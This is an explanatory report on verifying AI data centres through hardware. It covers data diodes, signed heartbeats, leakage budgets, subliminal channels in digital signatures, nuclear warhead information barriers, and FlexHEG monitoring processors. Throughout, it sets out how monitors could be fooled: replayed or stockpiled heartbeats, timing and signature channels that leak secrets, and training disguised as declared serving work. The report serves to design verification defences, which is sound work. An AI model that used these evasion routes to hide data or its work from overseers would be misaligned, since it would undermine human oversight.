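The certificates also depend on assumptions about the people around the device. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems assumes a competent installer and protection against unauthorised access. Fernández Otero assumes that staff with physical access will not try to defeat the diode, and that no other link connects the two networks. These assumptions are reasonable in a bank or a power station, where the owner bought the diode for its own protection. An AI operator has the same motive to protect an outward diode, which blocks the verifier's commands, but not an inward one, which the verifier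 relies on to stop the operator from smuggling out the results of undeclared work. Neither kind of diode stops data from leaving by other routes. Brundage and colleagues mention that somebody could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

### Open-source designs

Brundage and colleagues ask for open-source diodes and think open hardware designs could give auditors and companies more confidence in the equipment. One usable starting point is Wavestone's *DYODE* (2017), a do-it-yourself diode for industrial networks that is meant to cost a fraction of the price of a commercial one. The full version fills a slot in a server rack and sends data through converters between copper cable and optical fibre. The light version is slower and uses an optocoupler, a component in which a light source faces a sensor inside one sealed package. Wavestone has published the circuit-board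 files for the light version and a case for 3D printing. The project's code last changed in September 2023.

The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, maintains *lidi*, software that sends files and data streams over a one-way link. With a published design, both parties know what the device should contain. They would still have to check that the device in the data centre matches the design, and an optocoupler is harder to check by eye than the absence of a cable.

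### Why direction matters

| Link between the monitor and the outside | Can the monitor report? | Can commands get in? | Can secrets get out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward diode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inward diode | No | Yes | No |
| One of each | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Stevens explains that diodes seldom point from a secret network to a less secret one because of the large risk that sensitive data will leave with the permitted data, either by accident or because hostile software sends it. He recommends outward diodes mainly between networks at the same level of secrecy, to protect the sender from interference. The diode on an AI change monitor has to point in the direction he warns about. Like the nuclear plant, the monitor must keep commands out, but its data are as sensitive as those on a classified network.

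The speed of commercial diodes makes this worse. At 10 gigabits per second, a fully certified outward diode could send 1 TiB of weights out of the building in just under 15 minutes (2^40 × 8 / 10^10 seconds).

Brundage and colleagues have in mind a diode that only lets data out, and they expect it to put no additional confidential information at risk. That expectation depends on limiting the output to the small, pre-agreed signal they propose, perhaps with formal verification (a mathematical proof that a system follows its specification). Something ahead of the diode has to enforce the limits on content and timing, because the diode itself does not.

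An outward diode makes espionage harder in one respect, because a spy who has hidden a function in the monitor cannot send it instructions, queries or updates through the diode. The function can do only what its designer planned in advance. The diode also blocks legitimate updates, so someone has to visit the site to fix a fault in the monitor's software.

Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk on the requirements for such hardware, specifies the opposite direction. The core functions of a FlexHEG, the proposed monitoring processor beside the AI chip, must be able to work with no network connection, or "half air-gapped", with data flowing in but not out. One reason is that the chip's owner should not have to fear covert surveillance. The other is that some future AI systems may be too dangerous to have any channel to the outside world, and a safety device should not create one. He gives the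 example of a chip that checks its own location. Satellites would constantly broadcast signed data, and an antenna would receive it and pass it through an inward diode to the chip, which would never have to send anything back. New rules for the chip could arrive the same way, perhaps every ten minutes.

This works because Dalrymple's device is meant to block forbidden computations itself, so it does not need to report anything. An outside verifier would receive no information and would have to rely on the hardware being intact, which is why he wants a chip to become unusable when somebody tampers with it. The approach suits rules that a processor can test and enforce, but not change detection, because people may need to make a new assessment after a filter is relaxed, and to do that they have to know it has changed.

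An inward diode also leaves the owner exposed to whatever comes in. Dalrymple therefore wants the authority's policies to be openly disclosed and the owner's data to stay confidential regardless of future updates to the device. His specification only requires that the core functions work without an outward link, so an owner could add one for reports. Adding it would remove the assurance that nothing can leak.

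Fitting a monitor with one diode in each direction recreates a two-way link. Unlike an ordinary cable, this link keeps the two flows physically separate, so the parties can set a different limit on each and inspect them one at a time.

### Lost messages

A sender without a return path cannot tell whether a message arrived, and a diode's certificate does not guarantee delivery. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems, for example, explicitly excludes from its security policy any guarantee that data entering the device will come out the other end.

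In practice, losses can be rare. Stevens cites experiments in which a receiver with large enough buffers used up to 98% of a 10-megabit link without losing data. A monitor that sends a few bytes a minute would never approach that limit, so faults and power cuts would cause most of its losses.

The simplest remedy is to send each message several times. If each copy has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three copies of a message is one in a million. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so the sender should space the copies out. For larger transfers, error correction uses less capacity. *lidi* uses a method called RaptorQ, in which the sender calculates extra packets from the original ones. With 1,000 original packets and 50 extra ones, the receiver can rebuild everything from almost any set of slightly more than 1,000. The extra packets take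 up about 5% of the capacity, whereas a second copy of everything would take up half. Error correction also adds little opportunity to hide data, because the extra packets are calculated by a fixed rule that anyone with the originals can repeat.

Numbering the messages lets the receiver identify which ones are missing. Stevens's prototype did this, and he suggests also sending a regular list of everything transmitted so far. The receiving side can then ask for a repeat, but Stevens warns that an electronic request could itself be a covert channel, so a person has to relay the request.

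A change monitor can avoid such requests by including a running count of detected changes in every message, so that the receiver can tell from the next message if an alarm was lost. Any serial number should go up at a fixed rate, such as once a minute, because one that goes up whenever something happens in the data centre reveals how busy the operator is.

The US Naval Research Laboratory's "data pump" instead has a fast channel in one direction and a slow one in the other for acknowledgements. The acknowledgements make delivery reliable, but the machine sending them can encode a message in how long it waits before each one. If the pump sent reports out of a data centre, its slow channel would lead back into the data centre. Stevens also expects a pump to be much harder to evaluate than a diode.

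### Silence as an alarm

The monitor should send a heartbeat, a short message at fixed times that reports the current state, and the verifier should treat a missing heartbeat as an alarm. If the monitor sent a message only when something had changed, an operator could cut the fibre and the verifier couldn't distinguish this from a period without changes. Each heartbeat needs a digital signature made with a key inside the monitor. A diode carries whatever light enters it, so without signatures the operator could connect its own transmitter and falsely report indefinitely that nothing had changed.

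Suppose the monitor sends one heartbeat a minute, or 525,600 a year, and one in a thousand is lost by chance. A verifier who reacts to every missing heartbeat will have about 526 false alarms a year. Waiting for two missing heartbeats in a row reduces this to about one every two years, and waiting for three makes false alarms negligibly rare. The verifier then learns of a real interruption about three minutes late, which hardly matters for a training run that lasts weeks.

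Deliberate interruptions are a harder problem. The operator controls the building's electricity, so it can stage faults that look accidental until the verifier stops reacting to them. The two sides would have to agree beforehand what happens after a silence, such as an inspection or a suspended certificate. If the consequence is an inspection, the verifier has a motive to report silences that never happened. Without acknowledgements, the operator cannot prove that a heartbeat arrived, but it can keep a copy of every signed message that leaves the building and produce the ones in dispute. Heartbeats also create a small leak, because a compromised monitor could send a message by choosing which heartbeats to skip.

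### Freshness without a challenge

A valid signature does not show when the monitor made it. Remote attestation normally uses a random challenge to check that a signature is recent, but an outward diode blocks the challenge, so the operator might record good heartbeats and replay them later.

Serial numbers stop the simplest attack, replaying old messages, because the verifier has already seen their numbers. An operator could still delay every message by an hour, so that the verifier always receives accurate but outdated reports. Adding the time to each message exposes the delay, as long as the monitor's clock is right.

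*Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation* (Fuchs, Birkholz and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for attestation in general. Its method replaces the challenge with trusted time, so the evidence can travel in one direction only and can also attest to the device's past states. However, the trusted time stamps come from an outside service, called a "handle distributor", and have to reach the device, which brings back an inward path. The method never became a standard, and the IETF, which develops internet standards, lists the draft as expired.

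The monitor could instead use its own clock. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about ten minutes a year, which an inspector could correct on a visit. But an operator who can make the clock run fast could stockpile heartbeats. If the clock gains 1%, the monitor produces 101 days' worth of heartbeats in 100 days. The operator releases each one at the time stamped on it, so the verifier notices nothing. After 100 days the operator has a full day of valid heartbeats in stock, and can play them while the monitor is disconnected and the chips do something else. The clock therefore has to sit inside the monitor's tamper-protected enclosure, where the operator can't adjust it.

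Public random values would make such a stockpile impossible. Suppose a public service releases an unpredictable number every minute, a separate inward diode delivers it to the monitor, and the monitor includes it in the next signed heartbeat. The monitor must have produced that heartbeat after the number became public and before the verifier received the heartbeat. A private challenge limits the time in the same way. The operator can delay the incoming numbers, but then the heartbeats look old and raise an alarm.

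The drawback is that data can enter the monitor again. A 32-byte number every minute adds up to about 46 kilobytes a day. That is little data for installing new software, but more than enough to activate a function that an attacker has already hidden in the monitor. The risk is greatest if the verifier can choose the numbers. Both sides could contribute to each number so that neither controls the result, and the operator could compare what enters the diode with what the service published. The monitor's software should copy the number into the heartbeat without acting on it.

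Whether the inward link is worth this trouble depends on the validity condition. Switching to another model takes minutes, so a verifier who wants to catch a switch needs heartbeats that can be shown to be no more than minutes old. For a ban on training runs that last for weeks, a sealed clock and a yearly visit may be enough, in which case the monitor needs no inward link.

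## Limiting what a permitted signal can reveal

A data diode carries whatever its sender transmits, so the operator's secrets are safe only if the monitor can produce very few different messages. In information theory, if the receiver can distinguish N possible messages, each one carries at most log2(N) bits. A link's capacity is the most bits it can carry in a given time. A monitor working as intended would normally send much less, but the operator has to plan for the full capacity because an attacker may have hidden a function in the monitor that uses every available choice to encode secrets. The two sides can therefore agree on a leakage budget, an upper limit on the combined capacity of everything in the signal that can vary.

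### The leakage budget

Suppose the monitor sends a status once an hour, with three possible values: unchanged, changed or fault. The capacity is

24 × log2(3) ≈ 38 bits a day.

If the monitor can also send each message at any of 1,000 moments within the hour, 3.6 seconds apart, the timing adds

24 × log2(1,000) ≈ 240 bits a day.

That is six times as much as the message itself, and an operator who checked only the content of the messages would miss it.

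Even together, the two channels are far too slow to steal a model, since 1 TiB of weights would take more than 80 million years to leak. Short secrets are much more exposed. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in less than a day, or in a week if the status were the only channel, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it.

A fixed schedule closes most of the timing channel. The operator could place a simple release circuit between the monitor and the diode to store each message and retransmit it exactly on the hour. The operator can own this circuit because holding a signed message doesn't alter it, and the verifier would notice if it arrived late. Desmedt (1988) warned in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* that observation posts placed by treaty partners in each other's countries could send hidden information by modulating their signals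 or varying their timing slightly. The release circuit discards such variations because it reads the bits and generates a new signal. Cryptography alone cannot do this, and *Towards Signature-Only Signature Schemes* points out that a sender with an open timing channel needs only an agreed convention to leak data.

The format has to be fixed too, because a single spare byte for error codes would add 192 bits a day, five times as much as the status. The time stamp and serial number add no information if the operator can predict them and the release circuit blocks any message in which they are wrong. The same is true of a running count of changes, which must go up by one after each "changed" and otherwise stay the same.

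Skipped messages also give the status a fourth value, which raises the capacity to 48 bits a day. But to use all that capacity, the monitor would have to use each value equally often, so about 18 of the day's 24 messages would be alarms, faults or gaps. An operator who knew that nothing had changed would soon become suspicious.

### Hidden data in digital signatures

The digital signature on each message is much longer than the status it protects, and it can carry hidden data. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories showed this in 1983 and called it a subliminal channel. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) traces the problem to plans for monitoring a nuclear test ban, in which the host country had to be able to read every outgoing message but not forge one. In his simplest example, the sender has two secret encryption keys, and the host's decryption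 key recovers the correct message whichever one the sender used. The host sees nothing wrong, but a receiver who knows both keys can tell which one the sender used and so learns one extra bit.

A few hidden bits could have undermined a plan that the United States considered in 1978. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) says the plan would have let the Soviet Union verify the number of Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. According to the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, giant trucks would have moved 100 missiles at random among the silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would have signed and sent a single bit indicating whether the silo held a missile. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, so a subliminal channel would have let the Soviet Union target the full silos. The United States never carried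 out the plan. ScienceBlogs (2018) reports that Simmons blamed the cost rather than the flaw he had found, and that one reader doubts he remembered the type of missile correctly.

The ElGamal signature scheme shows where the extra bits come from. A signature on a message M consists of two numbers:

r = g^k mod p

s = (M − xr)/k mod (p − 1)

Here p and g are public, x is the secret signing key, and k is a number that the signer should pick at random for each signature. Many values of k give a valid signature, so a dishonest signer can pick one that carries a message. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, describes two long-known ways to do this. The signer can try different values of k until the last ten bits of r match the hidden data, which takes about 1,000 attempts. Or, if the receiver knows x, the signer can use the hidden data as k, and the receiver can solve the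 second equation for k. With a 256-bit k, the second method could carry about 6,100 hidden bits a day in 24 signatures, 160 times as many as the status carries.

The remedy is a scheme in which each message has only one valid signature. In the basic form of RSA, a widely used scheme, the signature s must satisfy

s^e mod n = h(M)

where n and e are public and h(M) is a hash of the message in a fixed format. For a properly generated key, exactly one s between 0 and n − 1 satisfies this, which leaves a compromised monitor no choice to exploit. Some versions of RSA add random padding, which would bring the channel back.

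Using less randomness doesn't prevent leaks. *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) showed that, in a broad class of schemes, a single random bit per signature is enough to leak the signing key over time. Some schemes that use no randomness fail too. They calculate k from the message and the secret key by a fixed rule, but a different k would also give a valid signature, and an operator without the secret key can't check that the monitor followed the rule.

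Uniqueness protects the operator only if the monitor sends valid signatures, since a compromised monitor could send stolen data in place of a signature. Ateniese and colleagues propose a filter that checks each signature against the public key and shuts down permanently at the first invalid one. They prove that the shutdown is necessary. A filter that only dropped invalid messages would let the monitor leak one bit per message by choosing whether to make it valid. The release circuit could act as this filter, and the verifier would treat the silence after a shutdown as an alarm. The public key could also contain hidden data, but Desmedt notes that the amount is strongly limited because the key stays the same.

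### What an honest alarm reveals

An honest monitor also reveals information whenever its status changes. With hourly reports, an alarm dates the change to one of the year's 8,760 hours, which takes about 13 bits to specify. The leakage budget counts those bits but doesn't measure how useful they are to a rival. If the validity condition is that certain chips do only inference, a status that turns to "changed" in March and back to "unchanged" in June reveals roughly when a training run began and ended. A competitor who also knew the number of chips could estimate how much computation went into the new model. If the monitor checks the weights instead, a year of alarms shows how often the company replaces its models.

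Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control implies that monitoring should reveal nothing except compliance, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this ideal to treaties on advanced AI. A signal that reports every change reveals more than compliance, because many changes are legitimate. Checking against a list of permitted states comes closer to the ideal, because approved updates then cause no alarms. The auditor who approves the updates still learns about them, but the foreign government that receives the signal need not. The operator can read the message sent by a genuine alarm, so it knows what the alarm reveals. Desmedt similarly notes that a sender can convey one bit by deliberately making a security check fail, but that the host can see this bit.

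Less frequent reports make the dates vaguer and reduce the capacity, at the price of slower detection. For a three-valued status on a fixed schedule, ignoring gaps, the figures are:

| Reporting interval | Capacity per year | Longest wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 833,000 bits | One minute |
| One hour | 13,900 bits | One hour |
| One day | 580 bits | One day |
| One week | 82 bits | One week |

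Weekly reports are probably frequent enough to enforce a ban on training runs that last months, but customers could be without an approved safety filter for up to a week before a report shows it. Whatever the interval, the monitor has to record any change and keep that record until the next report. Otherwise the operator could make a forbidden change on Monday, reverse it on Saturday, and avoid detection.

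Random delays would also make the dates less precise, but if the monitor generates them, a compromised monitor could encode data in the length of each delay.

The monitor could still send the verifier a heartbeat every minute, with a status that may change only once a day. The operator could predict the content of the other 1,439 messages each day, and the release circuit could block any that deviated. The verifier would then learn of a cut cable within minutes and of a changed model within a day.

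Keeping the first alarm on until an inspector resets it limits how much a compromised monitor can leak, without slowing detection. A year of hourly reports then has only 8,761 possible histories, because the alarm can start in any one of the 8,760 hours or not at all. If "changed" and "fault" count as the same alarm, the capacity falls from 13,900 bits a year to about 13. This rule doesn't hide the date of a genuine alarm, and an inspector must visit after every false one. It therefore suits a site where alarms should be very rare, such as one under a treaty, better than a company that updates its filters every week.

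### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Nuclear arms control faced the same problem of getting a useful answer from a secret measurement. Past treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly limited missiles and bombers, partly because inspecting the warheads themselves could reveal how to build them. To confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead, an inspector can measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement also contains design information. A device called an information barrier takes the measurement and releases only an agreed result.

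Brubaker (2019) distinguishes two methods. An attribute measurement checks whether the object has properties the two sides have agreed on, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium. A template measurement compares the object with a warhead already known to be genuine. The attribute method needs no reference warhead, but the owner might build a fake with the right properties. The template method makes faking harder, but *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) stresses that a false template would make every later comparison useless. To guard against this, the paper suggests that inspectors could make an unannounced visit to a launch site and pick a warhead at random from a missile on active duty.

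Britain and Norway built the barriers together and tested them in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement facility in Norway. Norway played the nuclear-armed host, and Britain played the inspecting country without nuclear weapons. The UK government (2010) reported that the exercise was the first field test of the technology and used two jointly designed prototypes. Britain and the United States also held a warhead verification exercise in 2010 and 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, which summarises a paper by Los Alamos scientists, reports that participants in that exercise had confidence in the verification process that was easy to disrupt.

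Later exercises brought in more countries. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which began in 2014, includes states with and without nuclear weapons. Its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concluded that tough challenges remained but that information barriers and inspection procedures should make it possible for several countries to monitor dismantlement together. Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, hosted the partnership's first comprehensive dismantlement exercise in September 2019, according to the centre's *Focus on nuclear disarmament* (2022). These were all practice exercises, and no state has yet tried to prove to another, under an arms control agreement, that it has dismantled its warheads, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026).

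The hardest part is building equipment that both sides trust. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that the inspector has to check that the device works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it, while the host has to check that it is safe and doesn't store or transmit secrets. Each side could tamper with the device while checking it. Under New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with the inspectors present, and stored it between uses.

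According to Kowitt and colleagues, an information barrier moves the problem from the warhead to the barrier. A modern digital barrier would probably contain chips with millions of components, many too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Other researchers have proposed using 1980s computers, whose parts are larger, but inspectors would still have to check the software. Kowitt and colleagues instead built a barrier with no digital processor or software. It consists of about 500 ordinary electronic components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to test individually. The raw detector signal reaches only 15 of them.

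The device fires a pulse of neutrons at the object and counts some of those that pass through. Slower neutrons arrive later, and uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of particular speeds. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive 54 to 58 microseconds after the pulse, which uranium-235 absorbs strongly, and those that arrive after 95 to 105 microseconds, which it does not. Inspectors see the two totals and calculate their ratio, so the barrier releases somewhat more than a yes or no. In the trial, a plate of highly enriched uranium, standing in for a genuine warhead part, gave a ratio of 0.372. Depleted uranium, standing in for a fake, gave 0.482, a difference of six standard deviations. To stop inspectors from inferring the design from the totals, the host places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam and uses the same foil for the template and the object under test.

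This is a proof of concept with simple metal plates. The neutron source was unstable on some days, and the main comparison uses only the two days when it was stable. The researchers have not yet tested the device against fakes made of the right material in the wrong shape. They also concede that someone could swap a component during manufacture or shipping.

As a precaution, the inspectors can supply n copies of the instrument and let the host take apart all but two. If the inspectors have doctored two copies, the chance that both survive is 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies. This formula somewhat understates the risk, because a single doctored copy among ten would have a 20% chance of surviving, and one may be enough to leak a secret.

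### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some researchers are optimistic that AI verification can follow the nuclear precedent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Baker's argument that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has already managed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the same argument as depending on focusing on things outsiders can verify, such as chips, and developing the technical methods early.

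Both papers also describe where the comparison fails. Chips are not radioactive, so border sensors can't detect them. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent of published model weights, which anyone can copy and run elsewhere. An information barrier addresses neither problem, because it can only produce results about equipment the operator has declared.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, but nobody has a comparable method for detecting that an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious problem for an attribute approach to AI, because the two sides would have to agree on a measurable property that makes a model safe. It matters less for change detection, which resembles the template method but compares hashes,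 which are far more exact than neutron counts can be. As with a warhead, though, the value of the result depends on the quality of the template. If the auditors overlooked a dangerous ability, the monitor will go on reporting "unchanged".

The nuclear solution to the trust problem is harder to apply to AI systems. A circuit of 500 parts can count neutrons, but hashing a terabyte of weights in a reasonable time takes the kind of digital chip that Kowitt and colleagues set out to avoid. A verifier could use a mutually trusted data centre to rerun parts of the operator's declared work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe such infrastructure as "a tall order" and call for work on it to begin early. The release circuit suits the nuclear approach better because it handles only short messages, although checking signatures would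 take more than a few hundred parts.

An AI monitor also has to work for much longer. A warhead measurement takes hours or days, after which the host can disconnect the equipment and keep it under guard. A monitor in a data centre runs for years beside secrets that keep changing, so even a small daily leak adds up. The template also has to be replaced for each approved release.

How much leakage states would tolerate depends on what they gain from the agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because AI is so closely integrated with other activities that verification would reveal too much. But it predicts that states would accept a relatively high risk of exposure for a treaty confined to artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because they would gain so much from it.

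## FlexHEG, a monitoring processor beside the AI chip

A short status message is useful to a verifier only if the device sending it can distinguish approved work from other work. A FlexHEG would make that distinction beside the AI chip, where it could read the weights, instructions and data, and would send out only the result. The idea dates from 2024. Its designers first wanted to block forbidden work automatically, and later gave equal attention to proving what work the chips had done.

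### From enforcement to verification

David Dalrymple of ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, developed the original FlexHEG concept. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, set two requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the checks without permanently disabling the chip, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Possible rules included a ceiling on the computation in a training run and a licence for very large jobs. The memo predicted that a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

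In the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) turned the concept into a first full design. Work had already begun on a proof of concept that would use off-the-shelf parts and cost under $5,000 a unit. Three longer reports followed in 2025. Petrie and colleagues gave an overview, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covered the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covered the uses between states.

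Because Dalrymple's original device would report to nobody, no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. By 2025, Petrie and colleagues considered this infeasible for early versions. Many safety properties are too vague for a device to test, so people have to examine at least some information. Nobody could justifiably trust an untried device without inspecting it periodically, and inspectors need a register of chips and their locations. The 2025 design therefore makes enforcement optional and lets owners use the device only for verification, so a FlexHEG can serve as a change monitor.

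### How data passes through the device

A FlexHEG has two main parts. The Guarantee Processor, called the secure processor in 2024, is a small open-source computer that collects data about the AI chip and checks it against agreed rules. The Secure Enclosure surrounds the Guarantee Processor and the AI chip and protects them from tampering. For verification, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough for the enclosure to show afterwards that someone has broken in. Guarantees about future use need an enclosure that disables the AI chip at once, since the owner could otherwise break in openly and keep using the chip.

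The most robust design adds an Interlock, a component on the chip's data path. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through a buffer there, which the Guarantee Processor can read. The processor then doesn't have to rely on the AI chip to report its own inputs and outputs, and the chipmaker doesn't have to reveal how the chip works inside. To check what happens between input and output, the processor can copy parts of the chip's memory, read its kernels (the small programs that specify its calculations), and use built-in operation counters and a power meter. An operator would have to falsify all of this data consistently to evade the monitoring.

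The closer the Interlock is to the chip's core, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes with neighbouring chips, and 128 gigabytes over the connection that leads to the wider network. Ideally, the Interlock also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure, so that nobody can read or alter it on the way to another chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. For the traffic between neighbouring chips, the share of an H100's computing power is

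900 × 10^9 × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%.

The same calculation gives about 0.5% for the network connection and 11% for the memory.

The device could check the chip's work in several ways. It could hash the chip's memory at random moments, and auditors could later ask for the full contents and an explanation of how the chip got from one state to the next. This is fairly simple but reveals secrets to the auditors. The device could instead classify the work automatically from patterns in power, memory use and communication, which protects the secrets but produces some errors. A third option is to let developers use the chip only through software that has no functions for forbidden work.

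Petrie and Aarne recommend a more ambitious method for a major research effort. The operator's software declares each operation as the chip carries it out, such as multiplying block A by block B and storing the result in block C. The Guarantee Processor assembles these declarations into a compute graph, a record of how each block of data was produced, and checks it against the rules.

Because a declaration may be false, the processor recalculates random samples of the declared work. It is meant to be about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip, so it could repeat at most about 0.5% of the work. As with spot checks on a Merkle tree, that is enough to expose large-scale deception, but a single false declaration among billions would almost certainly go unnoticed.

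The Guarantee Processor then signs a receipt for the work with a secret key stored inside the enclosure. Receipts can be combined to remove detail. If three devices each sign for the amount of computation they contributed to a model, another processor can add up the amounts and sign a statement that the total was below an agreed limit, and only that statement has to leave the building.

In a basic arrangement, the chip's owner decides whether to show such a statement to anyone. A change signal can't work that way, because the operator would withhold unfavourable signals. The device would therefore have to send regular heartbeats.

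### Firmware, add-on or new chip

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions to AI chips.

| Option | Data it can reach | Main weaknesses | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the server's main processor, inside a trusted execution environment | Programs and data that the operator loads through it | The operator can run other software instead; weak against physical attack | Fastest, but no figure |
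| New firmware for processors already on the chip or beside it | Potentially the chip's whole state | Closed designs are hard to audit; the manufacturer has to sign the firmware | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Hardware added to existing chips | Traffic between servers, and the chip's memory | Easier to detach; an attacker may falsify memory readings | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Hardware built into the chip or its circuit board | Potentially everything | Needs the chipmaker's help; cannot be added to existing chips | 3.7–7.9 years |

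The 2–4 year estimate is the time until deployment, while the 3.7–7.9 year estimate is the time until chips with the device have replaced the older ones in frontier AI development. The longer estimate consists of 1–4 years to change all the leading chip designs and another 2.7–3.9 years for the previous generation to become obsolete for such work. The count starts only when a chipmaker begins. Had one begun in April 2025, the date of the report, the replacement would have been complete around the end of 2028 at the earliest. Companies were about to build huge data centres that might still be in use after 2030, so Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which only the quicker options had a chance of achieving.

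Firmware is attractive because the necessary processors already exist. Nvidia's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control processors, and some of these run a system with full access to the chip, including its memory controllers. But outsiders would have to trust a closed chip, and Nvidia would have to sign the firmware update.

For a team without a chipmaker's help, Petrie and Aarne favour the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the data centre's internal network. It is already on the path between servers, can read the AI chip's memory, and can be replaced. Amazon, for example, puts its own cards into its Nvidia systems. But the large cloud companies manage and encrypt their networks in their own ways, and replacing these methods would be costly.

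The proposed programme has four parts. The enclosure would take 2–10 person-years, the Guarantee Processor 12–44, the system for declaring and checking operations about 24, and the algorithms for testing the record against rules 14 or more. That adds up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. Petrie and Aarne have in mind a budget of $10 million to $100 million. This is cheap by the AI industry's standards, and getting chipmakers and cloud companies to cooperate looks like the harder problem.

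*Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a variant that moves the monitor into the memory. AI chips keep their data in stacks of high-bandwidth memory mounted next to the main processor. A small open-source chip beneath these stacks, called a "guarantee chiplet", would directly observe the traffic to and from them. It could take snapshots, record instructions, and recheck random samples of the declared calculations and data transfers.

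Placing the chiplet under the memory has advantages over using the network card. The card's memory readings pass through other components that an attacker could tamper with, while the chiplet would not depend on any of them, including the AI chip itself. An attacker would also struggle to reach the chiplet there. Since several leading chips use the same memory standard, one design could fit them all. But the traffic is heaviest in that position, and manufacturers would have to build the chiplet in from the start, so the longer time estimate probably applies to it.

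### A training job on chips approved for serving

Suppose an auditor approves 10,000 chips only for serving a model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the operator spreads each copy over four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece and runs 2,500 copies. The Guarantee Processors hold a commitment to the weights and a list of the operations that the approved software performs. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar configuration, in which chips run only particular models with particular protections. The operator then secretly starts training the model on new data. The job would show up in several kinds of data:

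| Data | While serving | While training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in memory | The chip reads them but never changes them | They change at every step, so the hashes no longer match |
| Other memory | Mostly the conversations in progress | Gradients (the calculated adjustments to the weights) and running averages of them |
| Operations | Each input passes forward through the model | A backward pass calculates the gradients, and an update overwrites the weights |
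| Traffic between copies | None needed | The copies combine their gradients, about 140 gigabytes each, at every step |

Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1.1 terabytes for this model. That would fill 14 chips, so the groups of four would no longer be large enough.

If the operator's software declared the operations truthfully, the Guarantee Processor would detect the training job at the first weight update, because no permitted operation overwrites a weight. A cheating operator would declare serving operations instead. The processor would then recalculate some of them and find that the chip's memory didn't contain the right results. The operator could also do the declared serving correctly and train in the remaining time. Catching this would require checking that the declared work and the confirmed idle time add up to everything the chip could have done.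 Petrie and colleagues describe this kind of accounting for whole data centres.

Fine-tuning with LoRA's small extra matrices would be harder to detect. The hashes of the weights would still match, the job would need far less memory, and it could run on a single group of four chips. The processor would have to recognise the backward pass or the extra matrices. A monitor on the network card might miss both, because chips in the same rack exchange data over direct links that bypass the card. The monitor would have to rely on its readings of the chips' memory. A monitor in the chip or its memory would be much better at detecting this kind of fine-tuning.

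The four Guarantee Processors in a group also have to combine their records to reconstruct the whole calculation, because each chip in this example holds only a quarter of the model. Petrie and Aarne warn that a chip viewed in isolation may appear to be doing nothing unusual, since training and serving both consist mainly of matrix multiplications.

The FlexHEG processors also control which chips can exchange data. The operator first declares the connections it wants. Each processor then creates a random key for its outgoing data and sends the key, encrypted, only to the processors on the declared list, so other chips can't read the data. The approved arrangement has 2,500 separate groups. To train across groups, the operator would have to declare new connections, which would be a reportable change.

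A shared tally can show how much computation went into a result. Each Interlock keeps a list of the chips that have contributed to its data, with the number of operations each has performed, and sends the list along with any data it passes on. The receiver adds new chips to its own list and keeps the higher number for chips already on it. A single running total could count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If A adds its own 2,000 again, it gets 5,000. The list records 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, so the total stays at 3,000.

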